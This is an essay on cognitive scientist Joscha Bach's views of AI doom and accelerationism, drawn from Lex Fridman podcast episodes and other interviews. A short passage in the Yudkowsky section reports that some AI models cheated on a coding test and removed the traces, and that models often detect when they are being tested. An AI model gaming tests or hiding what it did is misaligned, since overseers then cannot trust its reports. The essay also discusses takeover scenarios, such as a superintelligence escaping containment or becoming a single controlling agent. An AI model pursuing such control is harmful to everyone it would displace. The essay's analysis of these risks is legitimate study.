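# Joscha Bach on AI doom and accelerationism: Lex Fridman Podcast #392 (2023)

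## The 2023 conversation and the two before it

Joscha Bach is a German cognitive scientist and AI researcher, born in Weimar, East Germany, in 1973. On 1 August 2023 Lex Fridman, who hosts a podcast of long interviews with scientists and technologists, released his third conversation with Bach as episode #392. It came out during a loud public argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, including AI research. Part of the argument was about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue aims that people intend or would endorse. Bach took two opposing positions in this argument seriously but adopted neither. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, expected AI to kill everyone, while effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement, wanted many competing parties to build AI as fast as they could.

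Bach studied computer science at Humboldt University in Berlin and earned a doctorate in cognitive science at Osnabrück. He works on cognitive architectures, which are computer models of how perception, memory, emotion and motivation work together in one mind. His own architecture, MicroPsi, simulates an agent whose needs and feelings influence what it notices and does. He explained the theory behind it in his book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009). He later held research posts at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, then worked at the AI Foundation, as vice president of research, and at Intel. By 2025 he was executive director of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. In 2020 the law firm Goodwin Procter reported to MIT that the Media Lab had hired Bach largely because Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, subsidised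 the cost. Bach has since called Epstein's crimes inexcusable and said that he never saw any hint of them.

Episode #392 runs just under three hours, and Fridman divides it into twenty chapters on its web page, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Joscha Bach*. It starts with stages of life, identity and enlightenment, then moves through panpsychism, communication in plants, fame and happiness before reaching artificial consciousness and suffering. Later topics are Yudkowsky, e/acc, mind uploading, Apple's Vision Pro headset, open-source AI, Twitter, advice for the young and the meaning of life. AI risk takes up about 24 minutes, including a digression on uploading, from 1:59 to 2:23 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach* (the times on the episode page are about five minutes later). Even with three more minutes near the start and ten on open source, the subject fills less than a quarter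 of the conversation.

Fridman often prompted Bach by reading his tweets back to him. Bach said he uses Twitter as "an interactive notebook" for exploring possibilities and doesn't entirely believe everything he posts there. So the tweets are weak evidence of his considered view, and his spoken explanations of them are better evidence.

### Seven stages and the worries that go with them

The conversation opens with a post in which Bach describes seven stages in how a mind understands itself. He derived the stages from the psychologist Robert Kegan's account of how the self develops.

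| Stage | Bach's label | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reactive survival (infant) | The mind builds a model of the world, something like a game engine |
| 2 | Personal self (young child) | A self appears inside that model, with needs to satisfy and things to avoid |
| 3 | Social self (adolescent, "domesticated adult") | The person takes on opinions from the group |
| 4 | Rational agency | The person sees that things are true or false whatever others believe |
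| 5 | Self-authoring (full adult, wisdom) | Values and identity become means to a world one wants, and one can change them like a costume |
| 6 | Enlightenment | The person notices that self and world, as experienced, are both representations |
| 7 | Transcendence | The mind understands how it is implemented and could run in other ways; hypothetical for humans |

Bach found the scheme useful as a philosophical framework for talking about how minds work, but he didn't defend it as child psychology. He said that his own children had not developed quite like that, and that people skip stages, return to them or live in several at once. He himself reached stage four as a lonely, mathematically minded boy and learned the group feeling of stage three only long afterwards.

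Then, at 23:17, he applied the stage model to the alignment debate. He said most people are at stage three, and he thought Kegan put the figure at about 85 percent, though he was quoting from memory. Bach argued that people who get their opinions from their surroundings fear that AI might have the wrong ones. They worry that it will say something racist or sexist and everybody will absorb it, so they think the system must have the right opinions and values from the start.

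People at stage four worry less about bias, because they expect a sufficiently capable AI to work out what is true. They still worry that it might turn them into paperclips, as in the thought experiment about a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The concern is that a system directed by the wrong function could do something horrible with no easy way to fix it.

Bach's own worry, at stage five, is that AI will not become enlightened fast enough. He argued, roughly, that agency is what counts in the end, meaning the ability to control the future, which he separates from intelligence. In his view, an AI that can write its own source code can take on any identity open to it, and may end up as something like a planetary control system. Humans could then coexist with it only if it shared purposes with them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give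 the answers that people rate highly, would not keep its values fixed. So Bach wants researchers to find out how to formalise love and build it into machines.

All this may well explain why people have different worries, but it doesn't show which worries are correct. If a company screens job applicants with a biased model, the applicants it turns away are harmed, whatever stage they are at and whether or not anybody absorbs the model's opinions. The stage-four answer doesn't help them either, since an employer can use a system with perfectly accurate beliefs unfairly. The paperclip worry likewise depends on the claims that a very capable system can have a bad goal and that people might be unable to correct it afterwards. Neither claim becomes more or less likely because rationalists make it.

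A minute before sorting the worries, Bach told Fridman that the stages are not scores and that the next one isn't better. Yet he calls stage five the full adult, puts his own concern there, and says it is missing from the debate because so few people get that far. He may not have intended to rank the stages, but in effect he does, and this lets him attribute disagreement to a person's stage when he needs to argue against it.

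Bach's argument does not depend on his stages. He claims that an agent able to rewrite itself will not keep the values its makers gave it, so only purposes it actually shares with humans can protect them. This is a claim about machines, and it can be debated without discussing anyone's psychology. It is also closer to the stage-four worry than his sorting suggests, and differs mostly in the remedy. An unenlightened AI in control of the planet is dangerous because it may pursue the wrong things, which was also the point of the paperclip story.

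Much later, around 1:57, Bach made a prediction that seems hard to reconcile with the worry about speed. Discussing whether AI would suffer, he said that an AI would not stay long in a state where it had no control over its own workings, and he agreed when Fridman suggested that it would run through the seven stages quickly. Perhaps "not fast enough" means that a lot of damage could happen in a short time, but Bach did not connect the two remarks.

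### Episode #101, June 2020

Three years earlier, Bach saw industrial civilisation as the danger. In *Joscha Bach*, the transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast episode #101, he described the industrial revolution as a bet that humans could control the entire planet. He said the world's population had stayed between 300 and 400 million before it, and that people then burned 100 million years' worth of trees "to get everybody plumbing". He pictured society as a beam reaching ever further over an "entropic abyss" with no land on the other side. He suspected it would break, but said he didn't know how it would play out.

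Fridman asked how humanity was most likely to destroy itself, and suggested genetic manipulation, nuclear weapons, and AI, whether stupid or superintelligent. Bach picked none of them, saying that bets on extinction are pointless because the winner won't be there to collect. He then turned to heat and food. He thought that within a century many places near the equator would be liveable only for people who could move from one air-conditioned space to the next, and that most people now alive would have no living descendants. He considered it unclear whether the species would die out.

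He was more concerned that the oceans might tip than that the present civilisation would end, since people would invent another civilisation. If the oceans tipped, acidification would kill the plankton, cyanobacteria would take over, and humans would no longer be able to breathe the atmosphere. He gave no percentage for this, but thought it didn't seem outlandish given the scale of the changes people had already set off.

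On this subject, Bach expressed little hope that AI could help and no fear of it as a killer. The transcript has no speaker labels, but a line about AI as an "escape latch" seems from context to be Fridman's, leading up to the question of whether Bach had any hope that AI could help. Bach didn't take it up and replied that being close to nature is no fun until you have subdued it. Earlier he had put the chance that technological innovation would outrun the overuse of resources as relatively low, because technology in the US had been stagnating since roughly the 1970s. Much later, while discussing how badly American institutions handle long-term consequences, he said that AI might help if somebody fixed the incentives.

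Bach already had a worked-out position on machine consciousness. He argued that only a simulation can be conscious, not a physical system. In his account, neurons feel nothing, but an organism benefits from a model of what it would be like to be a person with feelings, so the brain creates one, much as a novelist creates a character, and each of us is that character. Nothing in this account limits such models to brains. But Bach doubted that the language technology of the day was leading toward consciousness. Transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, learn which parts of a text to attend to. He thought this kind of attention kept track of who and what a text was about but did not produce the kind of attention that consciousness needs.

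### Episode #212, 2021

OpenAI released its large language model GPT-3 in 2020, before the second conversation. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Joscha Bach*, the transcript of #212, Bach compared it with a student project he worked on in New Zealand in the 1990s. His professor had asked him to discover the grammar of an unknown language by statistics alone, using English as the unknown language. Even with the university's largest computer, he could only capture simple relationships between words within single sentences. GPT-3 did something comparable across 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), a couple of pages of text, and also picked up style, some translation and a little arithmetic.

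Bach called GPT-3's results amazing, but noted that it made carrying mistakes when it added four-digit numbers, lost coherence in long texts, and forgot everything outside its two-page window. It was trained to predict the next piece of text, whereas people try to work out what causes what. He wanted a system that could choose what to keep in its working memory, the way a reader remembers earlier pages or fetches another book from the shelf. Later models have overcome the two-page limit and the arithmetic errors, so those criticisms apply to GPT-3, not to language models in general. Bach hadn't tried tools that write code, but said he would not be surprised if they proved revolutionary, because most programming in industry isn't creative.

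Fridman then asked whether Bach would sooner trust code written by a human or by an AI. Bach answered with the example of a hospital scan. He said Stanford bills the insurer more than $20,000, of which the insurer pays maybe half and the patient a quarter, while the scan costs perhaps $600 to perform. He didn't think the people who write the billing software were evil. He thought they were following their incentives. Given the right incentives, he was "quite optimistic" about AI systems that act on goals people give them. He was not talking about self-directed systems that set their own goals, which are the subject of Yudkowsky's warning.

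Bach made the same exclusion when discussing autonomous weapons. Fridman described an AI that receives the locations of five terrorists in a city and an instruction to deal with them. Bach replied that humans and AI would make different mistakes, and that the AI's would come from a poor grasp of the context. But he said, "The issue is not the AI, it's the automation." In his view, a bureaucracy can do this with a spreadsheet, and once officials let an automatic criterion decide whom to target, a person on the list has no way off it.

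Fridman objected that an AI could destroy a whole country by accident, while a human commander feels each additional death. Bach mainly blamed the chain of command that uses technology irresponsibly, and said engineers could have a neural network prove that a flight-control program is correct instead of letting the network fly the plane. He concluded that AI is good news if our institutions can use it responsibly, and that it will make existing problems worse if they can't. This is a reasonable account of irresponsible use, but it only partly answers Fridman, who was asking about scale. A proof that a program meets its specification also gives no protection if the specification is wrong.

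Bach was as gloomy about human survival as before. He compared humans to grasshoppers that had turned into locusts, impressive in number and probably not sustainable, and thought the United States was likely at its peak. He had become more specific about how to engineer consciousness. A conscious machine would need a perceptual system that predicts its next sensory input, a motivational system that determines what matters to it, and a third part that directs attention and remembers what it has attended to. Bach described consciousness as the third part's model of its own activity. He suspected that it was relatively simple, and that perception and its link to reasoning were the hard problems. He thought no existing AI had the unified model of the world that consciousness requires, but saw no reason why robots should not develop one in the not too distant future.

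### What had changed by 2023

Bach's pessimism about civilisation had barely changed by #392. He again described a fantastic civilisation running on a lucky deposit of fossil fuel, and he did not expect it to end smoothly. He did not have high hopes that humans would be around in a million years. He also repeated his remark about pointless bets, now in reply to Yudkowsky's advice that young people should prepare for a short life. He still held that consciousness is virtual, a representation of an observer and not a physical object. He spoke of playing the longest possible game, and in #101 he had similarly described culture as the part of a society that plays a long game on behalf of its great-grandchildren.

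The biggest change in 2023 was Bach's focus on self-directed AI, which he had set aside in 2021. He said that machines might gain control of processes that regulate life on Earth, that humans might then lose the ability to influence them, and that large-scale disasters could follow. He took this "quite seriously". He also expressed hope, which he had not done in 2020, and suspected that if humanity does continue, it will be because of AI. He had earlier discussed how conscious machines might be built, and now thought that building them should be a primary goal.

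His view of language models changed less. He did not think they were very dangerous yet, and he doubted that they were the right starting point for a conscious machine. But he no longer felt he could rule out that they would lead to AGI, because he had no proof of a boundary between language models and AGI.

Bach's view of whose survival counts also shifted. In 2020 he said that building and maintaining a sustainable civilisation felt most meaningful to him. In 2023 he said that life on Earth isn't about humans.

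Bach had written off the present civilisation by 2020, when AI hardly figured among his fears, so when he weighs a future with AI against one without it, the one without already looks bad to him. Someone who expects humanity to get through climate change could accept his estimate of the danger from AI and still oppose building it. His distinction in #101 between collapse and extinction also counts against his case, because he expected the survivors of a collapse to build another civilisation, which extinction would make impossible.

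## His answer to the prediction that AI will kill everyone

### What Yudkowsky argues

On 29 March 2023, four months before the Fridman episode, Yudkowsky made his case to a mass audience in the TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. On the same day, an open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it, because he thought it asked for too little.

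Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once an AI is smarter than people. Nobody can calculate where the dangerous thresholds lie, so a lab might cross one without noticing. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about humans, either. Engineers write a fairly small program that adjusts billions of numbers until the AI behaves as they want, but they can't tell from those numbers what it is aiming for. Yudkowsky likes to compare this with natural selection, which shaped humans only to spread their genes, yet humans invented contraception.

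He thinks an AI whose aims leave people out will have other uses for the atoms in their bodies, though he doesn't expect it to hate anyone. People would lose the resulting contest, he thinks, as surely as a ten-year-old loses at chess to Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. Keeping the AI inside a computer wouldn't help for long, since laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email them.

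Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky says the first serious failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone who might have learned from it. AI took more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. So he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track all GPUs (the chips used to train AI), cap the computing power anyone may use, and be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike.

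Yudkowsky and Nate Soares turned the case into a book in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky's essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) makes the same argument and adds newer evidence. The latest models usually detect when someone is testing them, and some have cheated on a coding test and then removed the traces. He takes this as a reason to doubt that a dangerous AI would give any warning.

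### What Bach concedes, and the comparison with Kaczynski

Fridman asked Bach to put Yudkowsky's case as strongly as he could. Bach didn't really do that, but he said that many people dismiss Yudkowsky with counterarguments he doesn't find very convincing, and that from Yudkowsky's perspective the alarm "makes total sense". He also granted that large disasters were possible.

He then compared Yudkowsky with Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995, but added that Yudkowsky would not be willing to send anybody a pipe bomb. Bach saw a fear of progress in both men. Kaczynski believed that technological society could never become sustainable and would destroy the environment and then its people. Bach also thought that a frightened reader of the TIME article might turn violent, and that Yudkowsky would have to take responsibility if people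 got hurt.

Yudkowsky's outlook resembles Kaczynski's only slightly. Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology, and he even considered exempting AI trained only for biology. Kaczynski's belief that industrial society will wreck itself is much closer to Bach's own view. Later in 2023, in The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, Bach told host Michaël Trazzi that becoming a technological species was probably disastrous from the perspective of life on Earth. Unlike Kaczynski, who wanted to return to pre-industrial life, Bach hopes humanity can get through by continuing to develop technology.

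The worry about violent readers is more serious. Yudkowsky answered it in notes he added to the article within two days, and again in the 2026 essay. He admits that a treaty rests on force, but says people can predict and avoid the force of law, unlike an attack by a stranger. He had proposed that states enforce a ban with conventional weapons, not nuclear strikes, though he did write that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

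*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* also argues that private violence would fail on his own premises. If someone ruined one AI company, others would buy its share of the chips, and if one researcher died, another would find the missing piece a few months later. Violence therefore doesn't follow from his argument, though some frightened person may still think it does, as Bach pointed out. That is true of any warning about a great danger and doesn't affect whether the warning is correct.

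### Betting on the timelines in which you are alive

Yudkowsky had advised young people to prepare for a short life. Bach replied with his old remark about pointless bets, this time using the example of a bet that the financial system will disappear, which nobody could pay out. He said people should always bet on the timelines in which they are still around, or which still contain the people or things they care about, "maybe consciousness on earth".

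As advice about how to live, this seems fine. A student who fears that AI will kill everyone in ten years still has good reason to finish her degree. It goes wrong as advice about what to do with AI, which a made-up example shows. Suppose humanity can choose between building AI fast and building it slowly, and count extinction as zero:

| Plan | Value if humanity survives | Chance of survival | Expected value |
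|---|---|---|---|
| A: build fast | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| B: build slowly | 8 | 30% | 2.4 |

Someone who counts only the timelines with survivors will prefer A, which scores 10 to B's 8. But B scores higher across all timelines, 2.4 to 2.0, and would do so as long as its chance of survival was above 25 percent. Ignoring the timelines in which everyone is dead is harmless only if the choice doesn't affect how many there are. An ordinary saver can't bring down the financial system by picking the wrong shares, but the dispute over AI is about choices that might change the odds of survival.

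In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made a similar remark about betting. He wrote that market odds could illustrate what he meant by a best estimate of a risk but could not define it, since "only a fool would bet on human extinction". So the missing payout makes betting a flawed way to measure the danger, but doesn't make the danger any smaller.

Yudkowsky had attacked a related habit in a 2022 post about "death with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to that post, summarises his view as being that humanity is very likely doomed and should maximise the log odds of its survival. Log odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of survival and the chance of extinction. In the example, plan B moves the odds of survival from 1:4 to 3:7, a gain of about 0.78 on a base-2 scale. On this measure, plan B is better than plan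 A no matter how good the surviving world would be under A.

Yudkowsky objected to people who assume something convenient because all is lost otherwise, and then plan as if it were true. The probabilities of such assumptions multiply, so three independent ones with a one-in-five chance each would all hold in less than one percent of possible futures. If a lucky break comes, it will probably be one that nobody assumed, and people who planned for an imaginary world may be unable to use it.

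The reply to Yudkowsky accepts his aim for the sake of argument but disputes his mindset as demotivating. In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still save the hand. Playing to your outs is close to Bach's advice, and probably the best version of it, but it means trying to make a win more likely, which could include slowing AI down.

### "You die, Joscha"

Bach had debated AI risk in 2023 with Connor Leahy, who had helped build open versions of GPT-3 and then founded an AI safety company. Trazzi thought the debate was too short, so he picked it up again by reading one of Leahy's lines back to Bach. Leahy had agreed that it would be good if everyone had a pocket AGI fully aligned with human values. But he said somebody has to work out how to do it, and if nobody does, "you die, Joscha, you die."

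Bach answered that he expects to die within about 30 years anyway. He said that death is currently 100 percent certain for him and Trazzi, whereas with AGI they may or may not die.

This conflates one person's death with human extinction. When one person dies, other people live on, and so does most of what that person cared about. Extinction would end all of that. Bach himself gives the best reason for the distinction. He told Trazzi that people project themselves into the future by having children, and that his own parents are content to go once they have done their part. That attitude makes sense only if there is a next generation, and someone who accepts dying at 80 can still object to everybody's children dying with him.

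The rest of Bach's answer was better. He agreed with Leahy that good AI won't come about by magic. He thought that plenty of people were already panicking about safety and too few were working on AI that can share purposes with humans. He called that work the most important safety research in the world. He also wanted safety protocols like those in biotechnology, and suggested starting with something small, perhaps about as capable as a cat. He and Leahy largely agree on this. The remaining question is whether anyone should build far more powerful systems before such research has succeeded.

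Bach also tried to reduce the fear of death. He said that identity beyond the present moment is a fiction, that people who give it up stop fearing death, and that worrying is a choice. Trazzi replied that worry makes people notice a risk and work on it. Bach agreed that emotions should be appropriate and helpful rather than merely pleasant. By that standard, some fear seems appropriate if the danger is real.

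They also disagreed about morality. According to Bach, Leahy starts from his preferences, such as not wanting to die and not wanting his mother to die. Bach objected that people can change what they want, as parents do when they make themselves want to take a child to the dentist. Trazzi thought Leahy was only naming something that any acceptable moral theory has to respect. Trazzi asked whether Bach would let him kill the family dog for $10 if he also erased everyone's memory of it. Bach said no, which suggests that he too has some judgements he won't give up for a theory.

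### The crash that is coming anyway

Bach's reply about civilisation matters more to his answer than the one about betting. He told Fridman that humanity will run until it steps past a cliff, and called this roughly the story of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome that used a computer model to project population, industry, food, resources and pollution. The trouble is delayed feedback. People do things whose effects arrive generations later and get worse even after people stop. When Fridman asked whether humanity might keep dancing along the edge, Bach thought it possible but unlikely. His hope for humanity lay in AI, which he said would make everything uncertain again.

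Bach suspected that the climate's tipping points lay in the late 1980s, as he said climate scientists had originally predicted, and that stopping emissions now would not turn the climate back. The second claim is largely right. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found in its 2021 assessment that warming would roughly stop once net carbon dioxide emissions reached zero, but that temperatures would not soon fall back and seas would keep rising for centuries. The first claim is much weaker. Ice sheets, forests and ocean currents have tipping points at different and uncertain temperatures, and scientists have not established a date in the 1980s after which catastrophe was unavoidable.

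He also told Trazzi that capturing the carbon from a coal plant takes more energy than burning the coal released. That would be true of turning carbon dioxide back into carbon. Capture plants only separate the gas and store it, which takes a fraction of the energy.

Even if Bach is right about the climate, the crash he expects, like the one he described in 2020, falls short of extinction. He told Trazzi that he meant the end of a peaceful, abundant technological civilisation, not necessarily of the species. Trazzi thought climate change could cause lasting harm, but that this was nowhere near enough to show that everyone dies by default. He asked Bach how likely it was that half of all living people would die within 50 years from causes other than AI. "I cannot put any numbers on this," Bach said, because too many factors interact.

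That is an honest answer, but his argument depends on how much a delay would change each risk. If thirty years of delay added ten percentage points to the risk of collapse and took twenty off the risk of extinction, the delay would be worth it even if collapse were just as bad as extinction. Bach needs delay to add more to the first risk than it takes off the second. He came closest to saying so when he told Trazzi that another AI winter, a long slump in funding and progress, might mean humanity had missed its last chance to build AI, because it may not be able to sustain technology for many more decades. That would make waiting dangerous, but he offered it as a possibility without much evidence.

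How AI would prevent the crash is also not very clear. Bach suggested that leaders can't plan because the future changes faster than their forecasts, and that everyone might one day ask a private AI what a purchase or a business decision would do to the species. But in the same interview he returned to comparing humans with locusts and explained the swarm as a prisoner's dilemma, where each locust has to breed and eat as fast as it can because the others do. Locusts with better forecasts would still face that dilemma. They would need a way to hold each other to an agreement, and people who could do that could perhaps also agree to slow AI down.

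Bach would not give a number for AI either. When asked for his probability of doom, he said that in the physical universe it is one. Trazzi narrowed the question to a hundred years, but Bach doubted that this made a difference, since even in the best case humans evolve into something they would no longer care about. He did think a good outcome from AGI was likely, and said that AGI wiping out humanity in a hostile act was possible but "not super likely".

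That phrase covers a wide range of probabilities. According to the philosopher Émile Torres, Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95 percent, while Toby Ord, also a philosopher, estimates about a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. Bach's phrase is inconsistent with Yudkowsky's figure but compatible with Ord's. A risk as large as Ord's estimate could justify a long delay.

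### Whether anyone could stop it

Bach told Fridman that thinking machines are probably something "we cannot stop from happening". He compared the difficulty of coordinating a halt to that of stopping carbon dioxide emissions. In a fuller argument on The Inside View, he said that once nuclear weapons are possible, somebody has to build them, and non-proliferation only means that countries with the bomb keep it from the rest. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in exchange for promises about its borders that nobody could later enforce. He argued that AGI would be even more tempting, because whoever lacks it risks living in a world that the other side controls.

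He added a technical reason, which is that existing language models might already be good enough for someone to wire a hundred of them together into an AGI. To prevent this, governments would have to roll back current technology and perhaps outlaw GPUs above a certain size. If researchers gave up on language models, they might find designs that need far less data and computing power and so would be harder to police.

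Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons. In 1945, he says, people feared that every country would get the bomb, yet they built a system to limit its spread. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of it despite hating each other. This precedent supports his case less than he suggests, because the system let the leading powers keep their arsenals, while a ban on superintelligence would bind them too. But the ban would not require any of them to give up a weapon that already protects it.

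The comparison with carbon emissions is awkward for both Bach and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky points out that closing one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler, whereas stopping five percent of AI research only delays the same outcome slightly. So a halt to AI must be almost worldwide to be worth much, which makes it harder than cutting emissions. But the largest AI systems depend on expensive, specialised chips that are in short supply, and inspectors could track these more easily than everything that burns fuel. As Bach says, better algorithms would weaken that control. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this by lowering the cap on computing power over time, though the cap might eventually have to cover quite ordinary computers.

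Bach told Trazzi that AGI was almost inevitable, yet in the same answer he feared that an AI winter might prevent it for good. If people can cause such a winter by accident or through bad policy, then AI is not inevitable. The milder claim that somebody will probably build AGI eventually leaves open when and how. Bach partly accepts this. He said that people can change who builds AI and whether it is born amid conflict, and he saw his own job as helping to make some of it good.

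Bach and Yudkowsky hardly differ on the forecast. In his notes to the TIME article, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his plan. He expected everyone to die, but still thought the plan worth proposing because a small chance of a ban was better than none.

### Delay and regulation

Bach made his boldest claim in the Trazzi interview when he asked, "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" Trazzi suggested the Cuban missile crisis, when people held back from nuclear war. Bach replied that this was not a delay, because nobody had wanted the war. Trazzi's example is not very good, but there are better ones. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted more safety data. During the delay, doctors abroad found that the drug was causing severe birth defects,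 which most American families therefore avoided.

That delay helped because people learned something in the meantime. Bach thinks people learn mainly by building. Cars became safe through experience, he argued, and slowing their development would have delayed the same cars and made them worse. Internet laws likewise came in response to things that had gone wrong online. He granted that AI might be the first technology for which this approach fails, but said that would be "somewhat surprising".

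The two sides really do disagree here. Engineers could learn from car crashes because most people survived them, but Yudkowsky claims that nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superhuman AI. The record of past technologies that Bach cites is some evidence that new dangers usually prove manageable. But none of those technologies could outthink the people in charge of it, so the record is only weak evidence about superhuman AI.

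Trazzi asked for less than Yudkowsky does. He agreed that a complete stop was impossible in 2023, but thought that some slowing would help, along with more work on detecting deception and testing models for weaknesses. Bach answered that AI research was still too slow. When Trazzi said that safety received perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the money going into AI, Bach asked how much Hollywood should spend on making AI movies safe. He wanted every company with a red team, which looks for what could go wrong, to also have a green team, which would look for the benefits lost through caution. This is a fair demand, and a green team could be useful even to a cautious regulator, but it leaves open how to weigh a lost benefit against an irreversible risk.

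His complaints about actual laws are more persuasive. He said the most visible result of Europe's data protection law was the cookie banner, which annoys everybody and doesn't stop hackers. He objected to a proposed European ban on AI that models emotions, because such AI could help in psychology. He and Fridman warned that an approval process like the FDA's, costing many millions of dollars, would keep small groups from building language models. If he were president, he would require every new law to name a measurable benefit and would repeal it automatically if the benefit didn't appear. That rule might improve a lot of legislation, but a law meant to prevent extinction could never pass the test, because there would be no visible change to measure if it worked.

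Since then, concern about extinction has become fairly ordinary. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky cites a statement by hundreds of computer scientists, Nobel laureates and others that ranks the risk with nuclear war. In October 2025, another public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe, and strong public support. Politicians have proposed a national moratorium on new datacentres, and they added limits on exporting GPUs after Yudkowsky told them that an AI in another country could kill people just as easily. His organisation has drafted a treaty that would gather specialised chips in a few datacentres under international supervision. As of late 2026, no such treaty is in force, and companies are still buying chips and training larger models.

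## Why he thinks accelerationism is probably wrong

### What the founders of e/acc wanted

Effective accelerationism grew out of late-night conversations in Twitter's audio rooms, where a few anonymous engineers complained about the pessimism in their industry. One of them, who called himself Beff Jezos, introduced it in a May 2022 tweet quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name "effective accelerationism" makes fun of effective altruism, a movement that had worked hard to warn about AI. Two months later, Jezos and another anonymous user, bayeslord, published their theory as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former Google quantum computing engineer.

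Verdon and bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's thermodynamic argument that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy. They see life, intelligence and companies as products of this tendency. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They want to speed up this whole process, and they don't mind if non-biological minds carry it on.

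Accelerationists base their case for competition on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They infer that a civilisation should adapt faster when it tries many things at once, and more slowly when regulators reduce variety to make things easier to control.

But Fisher's theorem doesn't guarantee that the variety will last. Suppose two AI systems each hold half of the world's computing power, and one has a fitness of 1.1 and the other 1.0. The variance in fitness is then 0.0025. By the time the fitter system holds 99 percent, the variance has dropped to about 0.0001, and it reaches zero when the other disappears. Selection removes the differences it acts on, so the theorem is compatible with a single winner unless something keeps producing new rivals. Fitness here also means only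 success at growing, which may or may not be good for people.

The founders made a better argument in March 2023, when they talked with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to a volunteer's transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), bayeslord worried that if a few companies keep very powerful models to themselves while everybody else has little, anyone who builds such a model for bad purposes gains a huge advantage. If the models spread, bayeslord argued, everyone's defences can improve together. Verdon added that no single model can be best at everything, and that millions of teams would find better designs than 200 researchers in San Francisco.

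The accelerationists didn't reject safety work. In diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc*, when the musician Grimes told them that their jokes were frightening people, bayeslord said he supported alignment research and studying how models work inside. He objected to measures such as requiring a licence to use an A100, a chip widely used for AI.

Verdon gave his fullest account in December 2023, four months after Bach's episode. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said he wanted an "adversarial equilibrium of powers", with open-source models not far behind those of the leading companies. He doubted that any AI would suddenly get far ahead of the others. He thought one of the biggest existential risks was that a few companies and the government would control all the AI.

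He also expected the market to make AI safe. He thought companies should be liable for what their systems do, so customers would avoid unreliable ones, and people would breed helpful AI as they bred dogs from wolves. This seems plausible for ordinary faults. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so liability won't make it any more careful about a disaster that would cost a hundred times its assets than about one that would just bankrupt it.

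### The paperclip maximizer and the basilisk

Bach had discussed e/acc over dinner with one of its main thinkers, and he told Fridman that the movement was partly tongue in cheek. As he summarized it, its supporters expect many AIs to hold each other in check and force each other to evolve, just as no single corporation has conquered everything, so they want people to work as hard as they can in all possible directions to bring this about. His summary leaves out the thermodynamics but matches what Verdon later said about competition. Bach called e/acc "a very beautiful position" that he suspected was wrong, "but not for obvious reasons".

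He had hinted at his reasons in a tweet that Fridman read out on the podcast. It described e/acc as the belief that the paperclip maximizer and Roko's basilisk will fight each other forever, so we will be safe and get free paperclips and a beautiful afterlife. Roko's basilisk is an imagined future AI that punishes everyone who didn't help create it, by simulating them for eternity. It comes from a 2010 post by a user called Roko on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. The tweet works quite well as a joke about e/acc, because the two AIs would have to stay evenly matched forever and neither would have any reason to spare people.

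Bach isn't afraid of the basilisk because, he argued, it would gain nothing by punishing anyone once it existed. The threat would work only if something carried it out automatically, like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, and an AI that doesn't exist yet can't set up such a machine.

Some decision theorists would dispute the claim that the basilisk gains nothing by punishing people. In one of their standard examples, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if he is sure that the man will pay him on arrival. Once they are in town, the man gains nothing by paying. But if the driver can tell that the man reasons this way, he will leave him in the desert. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares described in 2017, an agent should follow the policy that works best when others can predict it, even after the benefit has arrived.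 A basilisk that followed this theory might punish people for the same reason that a man who followed it would pay the driver.

But the driver can judge the man in front of him, while nobody can examine an AI that hasn't been invented. People who worry about the basilisk are reacting to a story, and they would react the same way whether or not the real AI ever punished anyone. A policy of punishing therefore wouldn't help bring the AI into existence, so even functional decision theory gives it no reason to punish. One can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes the people who did help. So Bach's conclusion is right, but his remark that the AI can't set up its threat in advance supports it better than his remark that punishing comes too late.

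### Why he expects a single agent

Fridman then returned to Yudkowsky's worry that the first superintelligent system would take control of everything. Bach answered that "a singleton is the natural outcome", meaning a single agent that ends up making all the decisions that matter at the highest level.

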